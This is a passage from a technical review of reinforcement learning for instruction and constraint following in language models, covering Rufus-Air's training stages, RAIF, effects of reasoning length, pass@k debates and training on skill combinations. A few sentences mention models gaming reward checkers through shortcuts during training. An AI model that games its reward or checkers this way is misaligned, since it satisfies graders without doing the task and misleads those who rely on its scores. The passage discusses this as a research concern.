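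### Constraint training as the fourth of eight stages

The Rufus-Air recipe begins with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. It applies supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and puzzles, then on programming, and then on constraint-following. Four later stages train tool use and general answer quality.

After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 88.3 on IFEval and 57.8 on IFBench. By the start of constraint training, its scores were 90.5 and 63.8. By comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 44.6 on IFBench after the full IF-RLVR recipe.

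The constraint stage uses two sets of prompts. The first has 14,000 single-turn prompts with two to six constraints each, all of which Python programs can check. The second has 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns, in which a model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by adding requirements, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions. The policy writes only the last reply, which must meet 2.7 criteria on average. Programs check some of these and a judge model checks the rest.

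The researchers removed prompts that the policy passed more than 80% of the time and prompts that a larger model, Qwen3-235B, failed four times in a row. They didn't remove prompts merely because the policy always failed them. The four-attempt test still discards many hard but feasible prompts. If the larger model passes a prompt 20% of the time, the test has a 41% chance of removing it.

Training used GRPO with the strict reward and 16 samples for each of 256 prompts per step. The run stopped after 90 steps, just under one pass through the data, while the reward was still rising. Responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. The researchers attribute the shorter responses to criteria that covered only what an answer must do. When they also rewarded optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers.

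| Test | Before the constraint stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions spread over a conversation) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The last two rows show no clear harm or benefit to other abilities. AIME has 30 problems, so the drop of 1.2 points is less than half a problem. The GPQA gain may be partly noise, because the same finished checkpoint scored 73.4 in another evaluation in the paper.

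### How much of the bottleneck a strong start removes

Rufus-Air made large gains with ordinary GRPO and a strict reward, without relabelling, hints or token-level credit. The researchers saw no serious reward hacking in this stage. They attribute this to instruction-following being close to what the model could already do. This fits the earlier evidence that shortcuts spread most where genuine successes are rare, although they give no measured rate.

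But after this stage, the model still failed 22% of IFBench prompts and 37% of AdvancedIF prompts. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on conversations with one to three checkable constraints. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the conversations, even though a strong model had solved every task at least once in eight attempts. Most models' success rate with three constraints was only about a third of their rate with one.

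The HiR experiments give a more direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues trained three models of different strength on the same data. On IFEval, HiR's lead over partial credit was 4.5 points for the weakest starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.5 for the strongest, Qwen3-4B. On IFBench, where all three models started at 30 or below, HiR led by about 4 points on each. A better starting model seems to reduce the need for special methods on constraints it already handles well, but not on constraints it still usually fails.

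### Checking a draft before answering

Reasoning can raise the success rate of each sample because the checker grades only the final answer. A policy can draft three bullets in its reasoning, count the words, find 66 and cut six before it answers. Suppose a draft meets each of six constraints 60% of the time, and the policy repairs half of the broken ones without breaking any others. The success rate per constraint rises to 80%, and the chance of meeting all six rises from 4.7% to 26%.

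Reasoning also makes each sample longer. If it quadruples the length in this example, the policy still gets 1.4 times as many successes per token. But if the draft already meets each constraint 90% of the time, the same repairs raise the chance of meeting all of them only from 53% to 74%, and successes per token fall by almost two-thirds. Reasoning is therefore the better use of computation when successes are rare, provided the policy can find and fix its mistakes.

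In *ComplexIF*, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Rufus-Air reports that constraint training produced larger gains after the reasoning stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning, especially on AdvancedIF, but gives no figures for the comparison.

### Why shallow reasoning failed to help

Asking a model to think step by step can make it worse at following constraints. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* that untrained models mostly paraphrased the instruction in their reasoning. For the houseplant request, a model might restate that the answer needs three bullets and a warm tone, then answer without planning the bullets or counting anything. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning averaged only 80 tokens.

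RAIF uses GRPO to train models to reason more usefully. An answer gets 2 points for meeting every constraint, partial credit for meeting some, and −2 for meeting none. The model gets a separate reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. It also learns to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and trains on mathematics problems as well as constraints.

To discourage shallow reasoning, the method samples answers to each prompt with and without reasoning. It skips the prompt if the best reasoned answer scores below the worst unreasoned one. This rule is much too lenient to guarantee a causal link between the retained reasoning and better answers, although Qin and colleagues write that it does. If seven of eight unreasoned answers succeed and one fails, the method keeps the prompt even when all eight reasoned answers fail as badly as that one.

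The table gives average scores on seven constraint-following benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 50.6 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 38.8 | 68.3 | 57.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.7 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| RAIF | 62.4 | 73.4 | 68.7 |

The smallest model gained almost 12 points, but supervised fine-tuning alone gave it 9. For the two larger models, RAIF did little more than recover the points they had lost when instructed to reason. On IFBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 28.2 to 29.8. The same model reached 45.9 with IF-RLVR, which trained it on constraints more similar to those in the benchmark.

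In ablations on Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, training on mathematics alone, perhaps surprisingly, raised the average from 68.3 to 72.1, while training on the constraint prompts alone lowered it to 64.8. Removing the filter from the full method lowered the average by 1.4 points, and removing the imitation of DeepSeek-R1 lowered it by 2.3.

### When longer reasoning lowers adherence

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, reached a less favourable conclusion about mathematics training. They added one to three constraints to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of prompts. The models they examined in detail followed constraints less often when they reasoned at greater length.

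Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so that pattern doesn't prove that length is the cause. Two experiments test this more directly. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model met a steadily smaller share of constraints as it was repeatedly forced to keep reasoning when it would have stopped. In the other, raising the length limit during mathematics training from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced full success from 19.1% to 14.3%, while mathematics scores rose from 28.7 to 39.8.

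Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's full success from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its math accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The repetition also made the reasoning slightly longer, so total length can't be the whole explanation.

Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics but not meeting constraints. The results are a warning about that kind of training and don't conflict with those of Rufus-Air, which trained on constraints afterwards.

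The effect also depends on the type of constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared five Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning lowered full success on IFEval by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, in both directions. Success rose by 5.3 points on constraints that need counting or an overall plan, and fell by 8.5 points on those that depend on exact wording or punctuation, such as a ban on commas. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the drop on wording and punctuation constraints was only about 2 points.

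Senthil Kumar formed these categories after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family are a better test of them. All four improved by 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and got worse by 5 to 10 points on exact form.

The switches suggest drawing some samples with reasoning and some without during training. Qwen3-8B passed 75.1% of the IFEval prompts without reasoning and another 5.2% only with it, so the two modes together covered 80%. Two samples from the same mode might also cover more prompts than one, but the experiment doesn't compare this with mixing modes.

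Long reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer. Vasileva reports that raising Claude 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second among the models tested. In reinforcement learning, a limit that is too low would cause attempts that might have succeeded to fail.

### Whether training adds ability

Starting with a more capable model and training it to reason both make successes more frequent before constraint training begins. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can then lead the model to produce answers it could not produce before, or only makes its existing successes more common.

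Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

A model can improve on average and still fail this test. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 50 of them 60% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rises from 5% to 30%, but the share solved at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

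Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but their starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The starting models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

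The models might have reached some correct answers by guessing, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, the starting model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning.

The test can miss rare successes, which matters for constraint training. A problem with no success in 256 attempts can still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, using a 95% confidence bound. A language model also gives almost every possible answer some probability, so whether the starting model counts as able to solve a problem depends partly on how many attempts it gets. If training raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the model has arguably gained no new ability, but the chance that a group of 16 samples contains a success rises from 0.2% to 56%.

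Cai and colleagues replied in June 2026 with a method that raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points, averaged over five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem and picked 20 problems near the edge of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

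The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every attempt. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so the trained models no longer solved 38 cases that the starting models had.

This is good evidence that a training process can expand what a model solves in practice. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the teacher's solutions supplied new information. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. If length limits or formatting caused many of those failures, part of the gain could come from fixing them.

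The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied more than its average suggests. It raised Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 score with 256 attempts from 12.2% to 36.7%, above the 33.3% from the curriculum. But it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a larger test from 73.6% to 55.4%.

Zhang and colleagues plotted pass@k on constraint-following for Qwen3-4B after training with HiR. As the number of attempts grew, the HiR-trained model stayed above both the starting model and the model trained with partial credit. They interpret this as a higher ceiling on the model's ability. The curves cover only one model, and more attempts also give it more chances to find a shortcut that satisfies the checkers. Training can also lower the ceiling, as Wei and colleagues' mathematics training did on IFEval.

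### Constraints never met and combinations never met

A policy may fail every attempt at a prompt because it cannot meet one of the constraints even alone, or because it meets each one separately but never all of them in the same answer. Sampling answers with each constraint alone, before sampling with all of them together, would show which problem it has.

Splitting the prompt doesn't help if the policy never meets a constraint even when it is the only one in the prompt. A low success rate is much easier to improve than zero. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy by nearly 70 points from 13% on polygon-rotation problems, and from 6% to 22% on pattern matching. On problems that required a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. A teacher's demonstrations or a useful hint could provide the missing example of success. Reasoning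 might also help if the constraint breaks down into steps the policy can already do, such as numbering the words to stay under 60.

Combinations are more promising, because the policy can already meet each constraint separately, and practice on shorter prompts can make it more reliable at each. But that practice isn't enough if the policy tends not to meet the constraints together. Suppose it answers the houseplant request either with three bullets and 80 words or with a 50-word paragraph. Each answer meets either the format constraint or the length constraint, but not both, so partial credit gives every sample 0.5 and GRPO gets no learning signal. Practising either constraint alone wouldn't help much, because the policy can already do that and needs practice at combining them.

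Experiments on mathematics and puzzles support training on combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) started with a model fine-tuned on chains of three operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised its accuracy on unseen chains of four from 4.8% to 14.8%. The same amount of training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of single problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three linked problems from 40.3 to 69.4.

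Training can even produce a combination that was missing from the training data. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed one arithmetic pattern and every longer pattern built on it from the training puzzles. The starting model very rarely applied these patterns to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget, but the trained model learned to use them.

The policy may still need some experience combining skills before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning helped a model that had seen two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning, but it did not improve a model that had learned only the separate skills. The paper notes that this result conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

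In most of these tasks, a model can finish one step before starting the next. Combining constraints may be harder to learn because they all apply to the answer at once. For example, adding a third bullet can push the answer over its word limit.
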